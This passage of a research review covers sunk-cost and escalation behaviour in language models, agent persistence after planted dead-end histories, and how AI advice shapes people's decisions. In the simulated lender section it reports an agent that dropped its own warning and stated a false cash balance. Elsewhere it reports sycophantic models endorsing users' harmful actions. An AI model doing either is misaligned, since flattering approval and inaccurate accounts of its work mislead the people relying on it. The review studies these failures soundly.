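### A persona with a stake in the project

The fourth study gave o4-mini the persona of a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for over two decades. That division was in decline, and a rival division was gaining momentum. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and his or her job and reputation were at risk. The executive was also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education.

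The model had to divide $50m between the two divisions. Over 2,000 trials, it gave the declining one an average of 68.95%, or about $34.5m. Barkett and colleagues classed the escalation as high or very high (a share of roughly 60% or more) in 97.45% of the trials.

They compared the average with an even split, but there is no reason to think o4-mini would divide the money evenly if it had no stake. In the first study, it gave failing divisions about a quarter of the money. They did not run a control prompt with the same two divisions and $50m but an executive who has no history with either, so the persona's effect could be larger or smaller than the 19 points by which the average exceeded an even split.

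The stock options are a more basic problem. Suppose that $50m would earn the company $60m in the growing division and $45m in the declining one, and that the executive's options pay $2m only if the declining division gets the money. Backing the declining division would cost the company $15m but earn the executive $2m, so a selfish executive would do it even on the first day in the job, with nothing yet spent. That choice isn't evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because it comes from a conflict of interest like the one Keil and colleagues found in software projects where the staff's goals differed from the organisation's.

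The model may also have been acting out the character it was given. The prompt asked it to decide as a leader "confronting sunk costs, reputation management, and long-term professional identity". A novelist with the same instructions might have the executive hold on to the division without being prone to the sunk-cost fallacy. The agreeable and disagreeable personas that Bose used had no financial interest in the outcome, and they produced no sunk-cost effect. This is consistent with a persona's interests mattering more than its temperament, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

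The distribution of the answers is also odd. The median and the lower quartile are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least half of the 2,000 answers, and possibly nearly all, were one of these two values. If every answer in the "high" group was 64.61% and every answer in the "very high" group was 83.60%, the average would be about 69%, which matches the published figure.

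These numbers are less round than one would expect from someone weighing up a decision, since 64.61% of $50m is $32.305m. The model may have calculated them from figures in the prompt, or the scoring may have produced them. Either way, the study provides much less information than 2,000 separate judgments would. Its narrow confidence interval, 18.54 to 19.36 points above an even split, reflects only the variation between repeated runs of the one prompt.

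Barkett and colleagues describe the scenario as extreme. In a milder version, a start-up might instruct its assistant to act as a co-founder who has worked on the product from the beginning. It is unknown whether that would make a model slower to recommend stopping. The fourth study applied all the pressures at once, so its results don't show the effect of any one of them.

### Other models and later versions

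All four studies used a single model, o4-mini, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the pair or persona study with a different model. Running more trials on o4-mini would not make up for this. *Bias Cascade* found that whether a simulation reproduced a human effect depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, not on the number of simulated participants.

Even the same model can give different figures at different times. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) repeated experiments on commercial models and found that the direction of an effect was usually more stable than its size. In one case, the rate at which models gave to a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name in the software had not changed. Direction was not always stable, as one version responded strongly to evidence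 expressed in percentages and another did not respond to it.

The 99.2% and the 68.95% are therefore poor predictions of what another model would do, even if the scoring was correct. A repetition is more likely to confirm the direction of a difference, such as o4-mini giving less after failure than after success, or equal partners escalating more than a pair with one decision-maker. The persona study had no control, so it found no difference that a repetition could confirm.

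## Tests of agents with a record of failed work

When a chat model reads about the $90m project, the past spending is one sentence in a short prompt. An agent in the middle of a task has all its earlier actions and their results in its context, the text it works from. If it has spent thirty steps failing to repair a program, most of that text may be a record of those failures. Mehta and Datta (2026) point out in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* that one wrong early choice can steer every later tool call. Repeated runs can even be consistent when all of them are wrong.

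A record of failure can hurt an agent's performance in several ways. Suppose a coding agent has spent 20 steps looking for a bug in the database when the bug is in the login page. It may keep changing the database code (persistence), turn to the login page but make mistakes because its context is full of old error messages (distraction), or stop doing anything useful while time runs out (inaction). The agent leaves the bug unfixed in all three cases, so a score for finished tasks doesn't distinguish them. Only persistence closely resembles escalation of commitment.

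### A planted dead end

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu of Amazon Web Services tested agents for persistence. They wrote a program that generated 200 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents and a question that takes four of them to answer. The program made up the names, so a model can't answer from memory. The agent has a search tool, which returns up to three documents at a time, and a tool that opens one document in full. It can make 12 tool calls before it has to answer.

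One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. According to the first document, the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory's delegation. Others identify the curator as Dagny Hollman, report that Hollman left the observatory in 1951 to start an organisation in Harrowgate, and name that organisation as Cobalt Laboratories, which is the answer. A false trail leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

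Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu placed ten searches along the false trail in its context. The searches were formatted as the agent's own tool calls and included the results the search tool would have returned. Xiao and Yu then told the agent to continue from where it had left off. A planted record like this is called a dead-end history. The ten searches did not count towards the 12 calls, so agents with and without the history had the same documents and the same number of calls available.

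Some agents started with no history. Others got a neutral history of ten searches for documents that belong to neither trail. It had the same number of results as the dead-end history, and its length was within 5%. The neutral history shows how much harm a long context does regardless of its content.

Xiao and Yu counted an agent as switching if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail. Call the switching rate *p0* with no history, *pN* with the neutral history and *pD* with the dead-end history. The total fall in switching then splits into two parts:

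*p0* − *pD* = (*p0* − *pN*) + (*pN* − *pD*)

The first bracket measures the effect of having a long history, and the second measures the effect of that history being about the dead end. Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, switched in 100% of worlds with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Its switching rate fell by 76.5 percentage points in total, of which 13 came from length (100 − 87) and 63.5 from the dead end (87 − 23.5).

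Eight of the nine models that took this test switched significantly less often after the dead-end history than after the neutral one. The switching rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven of them, and the eighth, Qwen3-Next, was an outlier. The ninth model, MiniMax M2.5, switched just as often after either history. A tenth model, Anthropic's Fable 5, could not take the test because its safety filter blocks invented tool records.

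Every model except Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of worlds, both with no history and with the neutral history. One productive search in 12 calls counts as a switch, so the test is easy to pass and a small effect of length would be hard to detect. An agent that wasted nine calls on Ilsa Kalvane before changing course scores the same as one that changed at once. The falls in switching count only agents that never left the dead end, so agents may well have lost more time to it than these figures suggest.

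### Whose work it was

If agents persist to justify their own earlier choices, they should switch more readily when the failed work is someone else's. Xiao and Yu rewrote the dead-end searches as a list of notes and varied only the introduction. They told the agent either that the notes recorded its own work so far or that a previous assistant had left them.

The label made no detected difference in any of the ten models, and for eight of them the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. The largest estimated difference was again for Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's. Self-justification predicts the opposite, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, before correcting for testing many models).

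Equal persistence under both labels fits the small and inconsistent effects of responsibility in the written scenarios. But it is evidence only against self-justification. A dislike of waste, which can extend to what other people have spent, would also produce this result.

### Persisting or answering too soon

An agent can also fail the switching test without putting further effort into the false trail. If it finds ten searches leading to Meridian Analytics, it could simply answer "Meridian Analytics", which would count as not switching. A sunk-cost effect should instead make the agent spend more of its calls on that trail.

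An exploratory version of the experiment suggests that stopping early matters. Without planting anything, Xiao and Yu made the search tool favour the false trail for the agent's first five searches and work normally after that, all within the same 12 calls. The table compares the results with the fall in switching from the main test.

| Model | Main test: fall in switching due to the dead end | Steered start: runs that reached a normal search | Of those, runs that switched |
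|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 points | 12.5% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 24.4% | 79.2% |
| Opus 5 | 15.0 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 21.5% | 79.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 58.5% | 81.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0% | 99.4% |
| Fable 5 | Not run | 49.5% | 80.6% |

Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 25 of 200 runs and switched in 24 of them. In the other 175, it had already answered or used up its calls. Its large fall in the main test may therefore partly reflect a tendency to accept whatever was already on the page. Opus 5 is a better candidate for real persistence, because it nearly always kept searching and still failed to switch in 29 of 199 runs.

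These are guesses, because the steered version had no comparison group whose first five searches were neutral. For the main test, counting the searches each agent made after the planted history and checking where they led would show whether the guesses are right.

### Sunk cost or the pull of the text

The neutral history also contains ten wasted searches, so the amount of past effort can't explain the difference between the two groups. The difference could come from past effort on this particular line of search, which would be a sunk-cost effect. It could also come from the wording, because the dead-end history is full of leads, such as the name Ilsa Kalvane, that suggest an obvious next search, and the neutral history doesn't suggest one.

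Qwen3-Next already switched far less often after only two planted steps. This is a hint that leads in those steps, rather than sunk costs, reduced switching. A sunk-cost effect should grow with the investment, but a lead needs to appear only once to suggest the next search.

There is good evidence that text in the context can influence a model's output even when no investment is involved. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. The model then received one word per turn and had to add its number to a running total. To test how past mistakes affected the model, they replaced its earlier answers with invented ones and controlled the share that were wrong.

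Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the record rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They explain that a model trained to predict text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Nothing in the task resembles a sunk cost, because there is no project to abandon and no alternative to switch to.

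Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Qwen3-Next's result is consistent with this, because Xiao and Yu used its "Instruct" version, which has no separate reasoning stage. They did not run any model both with and without reasoning, so the link to reasoning is only suggestive. Keeping a running total is also very different from doing research, where a model can reason at length and still hold on to a wrong idea. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong during a conversation did not recover.

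One experiment could separate the two explanations. Some agents would get the dead-end documents from ten searches, and others would get the same documents at the start as a reading list. If both groups switched equally rarely, the text would explain the persistence. If the agents that searched switched less, the effort would matter as well. Until someone runs this experiment, "persistence caused by context" is the safer description of what Xiao and Yu found.

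Agents also get stuck when nobody has planted failed work in their record. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, includes a manual review of 47 runs in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed. In 38 of them the agent settled early on a poor strategy without properly testing others, in 13 it repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback, and in some it did both. The review covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often the same behavior occurred in successful ones.

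### A game with a known best choice

Switching was clearly right in the search worlds, but real decisions are harder because a half-finished project may be worth finishing. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted a fishing game that Holton and colleagues had designed to study why people cling to goals. A program can work out the best choice in this game.

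The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind per net. Each turn, the game offers a certain number of each animal. Taking the same kind again adds to the net. Switching to a different kind empties the net before the new animals go in. The numbers on offer change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so a plentiful animal can become scarce.

In an invented example, a net holds 30 animals and already contains 12 crabs. If crabs now come three at a time, the player needs six more turns to finish. If octopuses come ten at a time, the player could throw back the crabs and fill the net with octopuses in three turns. Switching is better, though it wastes the 12 crabs. If octopuses came only four at a time, switching would take eight turns, and the player should stay with crabs.

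Molinaro and colleagues measured each player's persistence by an indifference point, the advantage from switching at which the player is as likely to stay as to switch. A perfect player would score 0, a positive score means staying too long, and a negative score means switching too soon. They ran each model 40 times and compared its results with those of healthy people from the original study.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
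|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | – | – |

On this task, people stuck with their goals too long, and GPT-5 stuck with them even longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more extreme, abandoning a goal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The game shuffled the list of animals every turn, so the model wasn't just picking the first one. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, gave up too easily.

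Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did not differ significantly from people in persistence. But Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets and more often chose badly when it switched, so its persistence score may reflect generally poor play. Gemini may have resembled people because it learned directly from the data that Holton and colleagues had published.

The game avoids a weakness of many written scenarios because the calculation fully counts the animals already in the net. A positive score means more persistence than the remaining work justifies. But as with the radar-blank plane, sunk costs and nearness to completion rise together as the net fills.

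A model may also persist simply because it tends to repeat its last choice. In the main task of the same study, players chose which potion to brew and tried to discover its recipe, with no half-full net to lose. Molinaro and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people, though it brewed its chosen potion correctly in only 7% of attempts. Someone testing recipes systematically would also stay with one potion, but would find the recipe for a two-ingredient potion within 12 of the main phase's 144 attempts, because only 12 recipes are possible.

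GPT-5.4 did something similar when it played through a website as a person would, often choosing the same potions and ingredients again whether or not they had worked. The length of the record was probably not the cause. When Molinaro and colleagues cut the history that the text-based models could see to as few as 12 of the 188 turns, the models' choice of goals barely changed. However, the models could still see their latest choices, which may be enough to make them repeat those choices.

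### Failed actions as a distraction

An agent can do worse after failures even if it isn't attached to its earlier choices. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Cost of Failure* using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding and moving an object. When the model Qwen3-8B tries an impossible action, ALFWorld returns an error message, and both the attempt and the message stay in the model's context.

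Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when it made no such errors and 6.7% when errors made up at least 40% of the text in its history. Much of that gap could be due to task difficulty, since hard tasks cause more errors and the model would often have failed them anyway.

Wang and colleagues therefore paused runs partway through and added one to three failed actions to the history, without changing anything in the simulated house or using up any of the agent's remaining turns. In other copies of the same run, they added neutral turns with the same amount of text. The table shows the change in the success rate, in percentage points, when they added turns a quarter of the way through.

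| Turns added | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |

Halfway through a run, the extra loss was 2.0 to 3.0 points. Three repeats of the quarter-way test gave nearly the same figures, but they used the same tasks and model.

Xiao and Yu used the same subtraction, but length explains a larger share of the effect here. With three added turns, 5.6 of the 8.2 points came from having more text of any kind, compared with only 13 of the 76.5 points that Qwen3-Next lost in the search worlds. Unlike a few impossible actions, a dead end gives the model a path to keep following.

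Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when Wang and colleagues deleted one failed turn from the history and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted two. They made the two comparisons on different sets of runs, so the larger gain does not show that the second failure caused most of the harm. Deleting a failed turn also shortens the context, and they did not separate the benefit of a shorter context from the benefit of removing the error.

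The study measured whether the agent finished the task, not whether it changed its approach. The most natural explanation is distraction, because an agent can hardly continue a course of action that is impossible. In practice, however, distraction is hard to separate from persistence. In one run, the agent picked up a bowl, tried an unavailable action and then went into a loop of invalid actions, which is persistence on a very small scale.

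Clearing the context between tasks does not always remove the problem, because some agents save lessons from past work and reuse them later. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken lesson can return after it is deleted. The agent acts on the lesson, the record of those actions contains the mistake, and the agent draws the same lesson from that record again.

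### Agents that fail by not acting

A company can also fail because its manager does nothing. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated consumer lender's finances for up to 132 months. The lender starts with $15m in cash, and the run ends if the balance falls below zero. Each month the agent can make up to 20 tool calls to look up information, but it can take only one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or pass.

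Only 16% of the agents' runs survived to the end of the simulation. Two finance professionals played the same simulation, and both survived. They closed the books in about 94% of months and passed in about 2%. Most agents usually passed and rarely closed the books. GPT-5.4 passed in 99.1% of its actions, and none of its runs survived.

Early in one run, GPT-5.4 noticed that the lender's operations had generated only $170,000 of cash over the past year while new loans had absorbed $52.1m, and concluded that survival depended on slowing growth or raising capital soon. It then ran a forecast on the default assumptions, which showed cash rising, and dropped the concern. It never raised money or closed the books. Near the end it wrote that cash was "healthy at $6.3M". It was relying on the previous month's figure, and the true balance was about $0.55m. The lender ran out of money a month later.

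Qwen3.5-397B put in far more effort but also failed. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, it kept running forecasts in which the loan book grew by 2% or 3% a month, while the actual loan book was shrinking. It first asked for money in month 33, with $261,000 left, although new funds take one to six months to arrive. It never closed the books in any of its five runs, and only one run survived.

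Both agents stayed on a failing course, which can resemble escalation. Qwen3.5-397B seems to have persisted with its growth plan, but GPT-5.4 had largely stopped checking the evidence that the course was failing, which looks more like neglect. Neither result shows a sunk-cost effect, because Han and colleagues did not vary past spending and the agents had no option to wind the company up.

A long record of failure is also an unlikely cause, because the software cleared the conversation at the start of every month and the agent kept only the notes it had chosen to save. Clearing the conversation may have made neglect more likely, since an agent that saved few notes would lose track of its earlier worries and mistakes.

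## Audits of AI advice and trials with people who receive it

The agent running the simulated lender made its own decisions, but people who ask a model about a troubled project usually decide for themselves, so the outcome depends on what they do after reading the answer. The advice could weaken the sunk-cost effect if it ignores past spending, or strengthen it if it agrees with whatever they already want. Only one trial seems to have measured the effect in people with and without AI advice, and the advice cut it by almost half.

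### A meeting room that is already paid for

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, ran an online trial in August 2025 with adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) analyses the answers of 3,793 of them. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel conference room for their club's annual meeting, and that the local library then offered a free room with better facilities and easier parking. Half read that they had already paid the hotel a non-refundable $300. The other half read that they had paid a non-refundable $30 deposit and would owe another $270 on the day.

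BIT also split people at random into four groups. One had no model. A second could consult Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash if they wished. A third had to send the model at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to message the model, but BIT had instructed it to ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving answers. The shares below are approximate because they add adjusted differences from BIT's regression to the raw share in the group that had no model.

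| Access to the model | Chose the hotel, $30 paid | Chose the hotel, $300 paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 52% | 29 points |
| Optional | 24% | 47% | 23 points |
| Required | 16% | 32% | 16 points |
| Required, questions only | 29% | 53% | 24 points |

Only the group that had to consult the ordinary model differed significantly from the group without a model, with a reduction of 13 points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 21). The model's advice was that the library was the better choice whatever people had spent. Most followed it, but about a third of those who had paid $300 stayed with the hotel.

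The questions had much less effect. People who received them were as likely to keep the $300 room as people who got no help. Their gap was slightly smaller only because more of them chose the hotel when they still owed it $270, which was the worst option in the exercise.

The 29-point gap does not isolate the sunk-cost effect, because the two versions differ in future cost as well as past spending. Someone with an unstated reason to prefer the hotel, such as not wanting to tell every member about a change of venue, could sensibly stay when it costs nothing more and leave when it costs another $270. The advice may have worked partly by persuading people that such reasons were unimportant. But the library was free and better in both versions, so moving people out of the $300 room looks like an improvement whichever explanation is right.

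Many people also dropped out when they had to use the model. In the group without it, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it and 65% of those who got questions. If the people who quit were mostly the ones who would have kept the hotel room, the model would look more helpful than it was. BIT calculated that in the worst case, with dropouts giving the most extreme answers, some of its results, including those on sunk costs, could shrink a lot or reverse. Without that assumption, the gap still fell from 27 points to 14 among all 4,412 people who answered the hotel question, including those who left later and those BIT had removed for answering too fast.

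BIT then took the model away and asked how likely people were to see a film with terrible reviews. Some had already bought a $20 ticket and others would have to buy one. Earlier access to the model made no significant difference to the gap between the two groups. People apparently changed one choice because of the advice but didn't learn a rule that they applied to the next. But the film question is a crude test of this, because even someone who had learned to ignore sunk costs would be more willing to go if they already had a ticket.

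In the same trial, the model reduced one bias in the people it advised but amplified another, the decoy effect, in the same sample and with much the same instructions. The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Adding a decoy magazine subscription reduced the share choosing the cheapest subscription by about 10 percentage points among people without a model and by about 30 among those who had to consult it. In some of BIT's own test conversations, the model correctly identified the decoy and then recommended the option it was meant to promote.

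### Plans already in place

A University of Waterloo audit counted how often models backed an existing plan, using policy questions whose answers were often much less obvious than the fairly obvious answer to the hotel question. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović published the results in *Environmental Research Communications* as *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. According to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), they used 11 models and nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and policy. Models agreed to proceed 70% of the time when a plan was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new.

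Those two figures come from the policy questions, which the researchers put to six of the models. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks about a rule that would stop wind turbines during bird migration, losing 1% of the emissions savings. The chatbot advises against adopting the rule when it is new, but advises keeping it when it already exists and the staffer asks about repealing it. The researchers ran each of the 24 scenarios at every whole-percentage trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 answers in total.

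ScholarPeer also reports an odds ratio of 7.5, but the raw percentages imply only about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66). The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares each scenario with its own counterpart. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, so the result was not due to one unusual chatbot.

This is status quo bias rather than a sunk-cost effect, because the prompts varied whether a policy existed, not how much anyone had spent on it. A pure status quo bias would lead a model to favor keeping a bus route that a town runs with donated vehicles, even though the town has sunk no money into it. If the model showed only a sunk-cost effect, it would instead favor continuing with a route that a town has paid $2m for but not yet opened.

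The audit still matters here because most failing projects have both features. A half-built system has a budget line, a team and a place in the plan, and a manager who asks whether to cancel it is asking about a change. A model that favours existing arrangements could recommend continuing even if it ignores the money already spent.

The lean toward the status quo may be partly reasonable. Somebody once found an existing policy persuasive, and repealing it takes effort. The researchers also found that chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a result they call tentative. That user probably owns a charger, which makes the next electric car cheaper to run. The 36-point difference on policies is harder to justify, since the trade-off itself was identical.

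Another possible cause is a preference for the word "no". If the questions about existing policies mostly ask about repeal, as the wind turbine example does, a model that tended to answer "no" would reject new plans and keep old ones even if it had no preference for the status quo. There is evidence of such a tendency. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and leaned towards "no" even when rewording made "yes" the equivalent answer.

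Which explanation is right matters to someone with a failing project. A status quo bias would favour continuing however the person phrased the question. A bias towards answering "no" would favour continuing if they asked "Should we cancel?" and stopping if they asked "Should we carry on?" A preference for inaction would favour continuing if the project's funding renews automatically and stopping if the funding needs a new vote.

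The lean did not appear in every test, either. The Waterloo researchers found no clear sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating, although those questions were less tightly controlled. The models Malberg and colleagues tested leaned away from the status quo on average.

### Agreeing with the person who asks

Unlike the staffer in the Waterloo prompts, real users often express a preference. A founder might write, "We've put two years into this and I honestly think we're close. Is it worth pushing on?" That message combines past effort, a hopeful forecast and a wish to continue, and a sycophantic model would go along with the wish.

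Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorse what users say they have done or plan to do. They divided the number of answers that explicitly approved of the user's action by the number that explicitly approved or disapproved.

Human advisers approved in 39% of cases on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The models' reported rate was 47% higher, which would mean about 57% if the figure is relative and 86% if it is in percentage points. On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as deception or irresponsibility, the models approved in 47% of cases. These rates exclude answers that took no explicit side, and the typical model took one on only about 29% of the ordinary requests and 22% of the statements.

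The most quoted result comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This selection somewhat exaggerates the models' lean towards the poster, because any judge who sometimes disagrees with the community could only do so in the poster's favour. Even so, 51% is a high rate of disagreement on cases the community had settled.

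None of these questions was about a failing investment, and there is evidence that models don't always agree with a plan when the results are bad. In the adviser study by Barkett and colleagues, o4-mini never endorsed a vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division. But the vice-president presented the plan alongside five years of results, whereas a founder describing their own project chooses which results to mention.

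A sycophantic model could reproduce users' sunk-cost bias in its advice even if it has no such bias itself. Suppose past spending raises the share of founders who want to continue from 40% to 60%, and a model agrees with the founder three times out of four regardless of the facts. Without past spending, the model recommends continuing to 45% of founders (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60%). With past spending, it recommends continuing to 55% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%). Past spending raises the share by 10 percentage points, although it has no direct effect on the model. A test that adds a sentence about money already spent, but doesn't mention what the user wants, would find no bias in this model.

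The same model would also encourage founders who want to abandon good projects, since sycophancy favors whatever the user already wants to do. It would increase escalation overall only because people who have already spent a lot tend to want to carry on.

The effects of an AI model's agreement on people are clearer for personal conflicts than for projects. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people read a dilemma and either a sycophantic answer or one that matched the crowd's verdict. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

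| Effect of the sycophantic model, on a seven-point scale | Written dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Apologising resembles de-escalation, since it means giving up a position one has defended. The smaller effects with people's own conflicts are probably the better guide to real use. Both experiments compared two kinds of AI advice, with no group that received no advice. Some of the difference may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves, so the results can't show that sycophantic advice leaves people more stubborn than no advice would.

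The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A similar omission in project advice would be serious. An adviser who discusses only how to finish ignores what else the team could do with the next year, and the team needs to compare the two to decide whether to continue.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A founder who tries two assistants may therefore settle on the one whose answers support the project.

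*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) cites research finding that human advice also often matches the opinion of the person asking. A sycophantic model may therefore be no worse than the colleague a founder would otherwise have asked, but few studies compare the two.

### How readily people follow advice

Bad advice does harm only if people act on it. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers deliberately chose details that this model nearly always got wrong.

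In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. Across the experiments with no money at stake, access to the model reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

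Small payments helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the model less and overrode it more. In the last experiment, where people saw the advice without asking for it, payments raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, compared with 27% among people who didn't get the advice.

In a project decision, the equivalent of declining to answer is to say that nobody knows enough yet and get a fresh estimate of the cost to complete. If fluent advice also makes managers less likely to do this, it could do harm even when it doesn't favour continuing. However, a manager who has run a project for two years has an opinion to defend, unlike someone guessing the colour of a cartoon turtle, and might ignore advice that they would have accepted about a film.

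Other experiments provide more evidence that people have trouble telling good advice from bad than that they follow all of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People overrode it in 30.5% of trials, rejecting about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice. They were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always agreed. More informative displays made people agree more often with both good and bad advice.

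*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted how much they relied on a model when they learned the right answer after each question. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right four times. People deciding whether to continue a project get very little feedback of this kind. They may not find out for years whether finishing was worth it, and if they stop, they never learn what the finished product would have earned.

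In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, however, advice did not change what people did when their choices had real consequences. Participants discussed a decision about giving with a chatbot or another participant, or received no advice. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind affected their behavior. The hotel room and the quarrels involved only hypothetical choices or stated intentions, so the effects found there may be larger than they would be for decisions involving real money. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. This reluctance gives people some protection, but little against a model that can write a good justification for either choice.

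Who delivers the advice also affects whether people follow it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, in which customers were more likely to follow investment advice from a banker working with AI than from AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier investments. A board may therefore give more weight to an AI recommendation to continue when a consultant or finance director presents it as their own view.

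### Managers with a failing project

A trial of AI advice on escalation would give managers a failing project, let some of them consult a model and count how many continue. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) proposed a very similar trial, with a simulated project and random assignment to an AI aid, but reported no results. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this kind since, so how much AI advice amplifies escalation in organisations remains unmeasured.

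The closest evidence is about related decisions. Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior participants a vignette about investing in research and development. They argue that AI-based advice changes what people choose and skews how they perceive the outcomes. An investment decision is close to Staw's task, but these participants were not deciding whether to rescue something that was failing.

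For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work on their own projects for an hour each and classified 2,013 actions. They judged 56.4% of the actions involving a model to be biased. The rate for all other actions, calculated from their totals, was about 44%. The biases that the researchers call fixation most often led developers to undo their work later.

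This is weak evidence that working with a model makes it harder to drop a bad approach. Developers may turn to a model for the harder parts of a job, where they would make more mistakes anyway. The researchers could also see which actions involved a model when they judged which were biased. An hour of coding also doesn't involve a budget, a board or anyone whose career depends on the result.

Organisational settings could strengthen or weaken the effect of advice. A written recommendation to stop might help a manager justify stopping, as outside reviews did in Denver and London. But a manager can commission a review from a model for almost nothing, and can commission another if the answer is unwelcome. If a model recommends stopping 80% of the time, a manager who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one answer that favours continuing (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67), and can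 take only that answer to the board. A trial that gave each manager a single answer would not capture this.

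## Causes inside the models and attempts to correct them

If a model tends to advise people to continue what they have started, a company can reword the prompt, retrain the model or alter its internal activity. How likely each change is to work depends on the cause of this tendency.

| Possible cause | Predicted effect of mentioning past spending | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Copying how people behave | More willing to continue | Everyday stories like the ones people tell |
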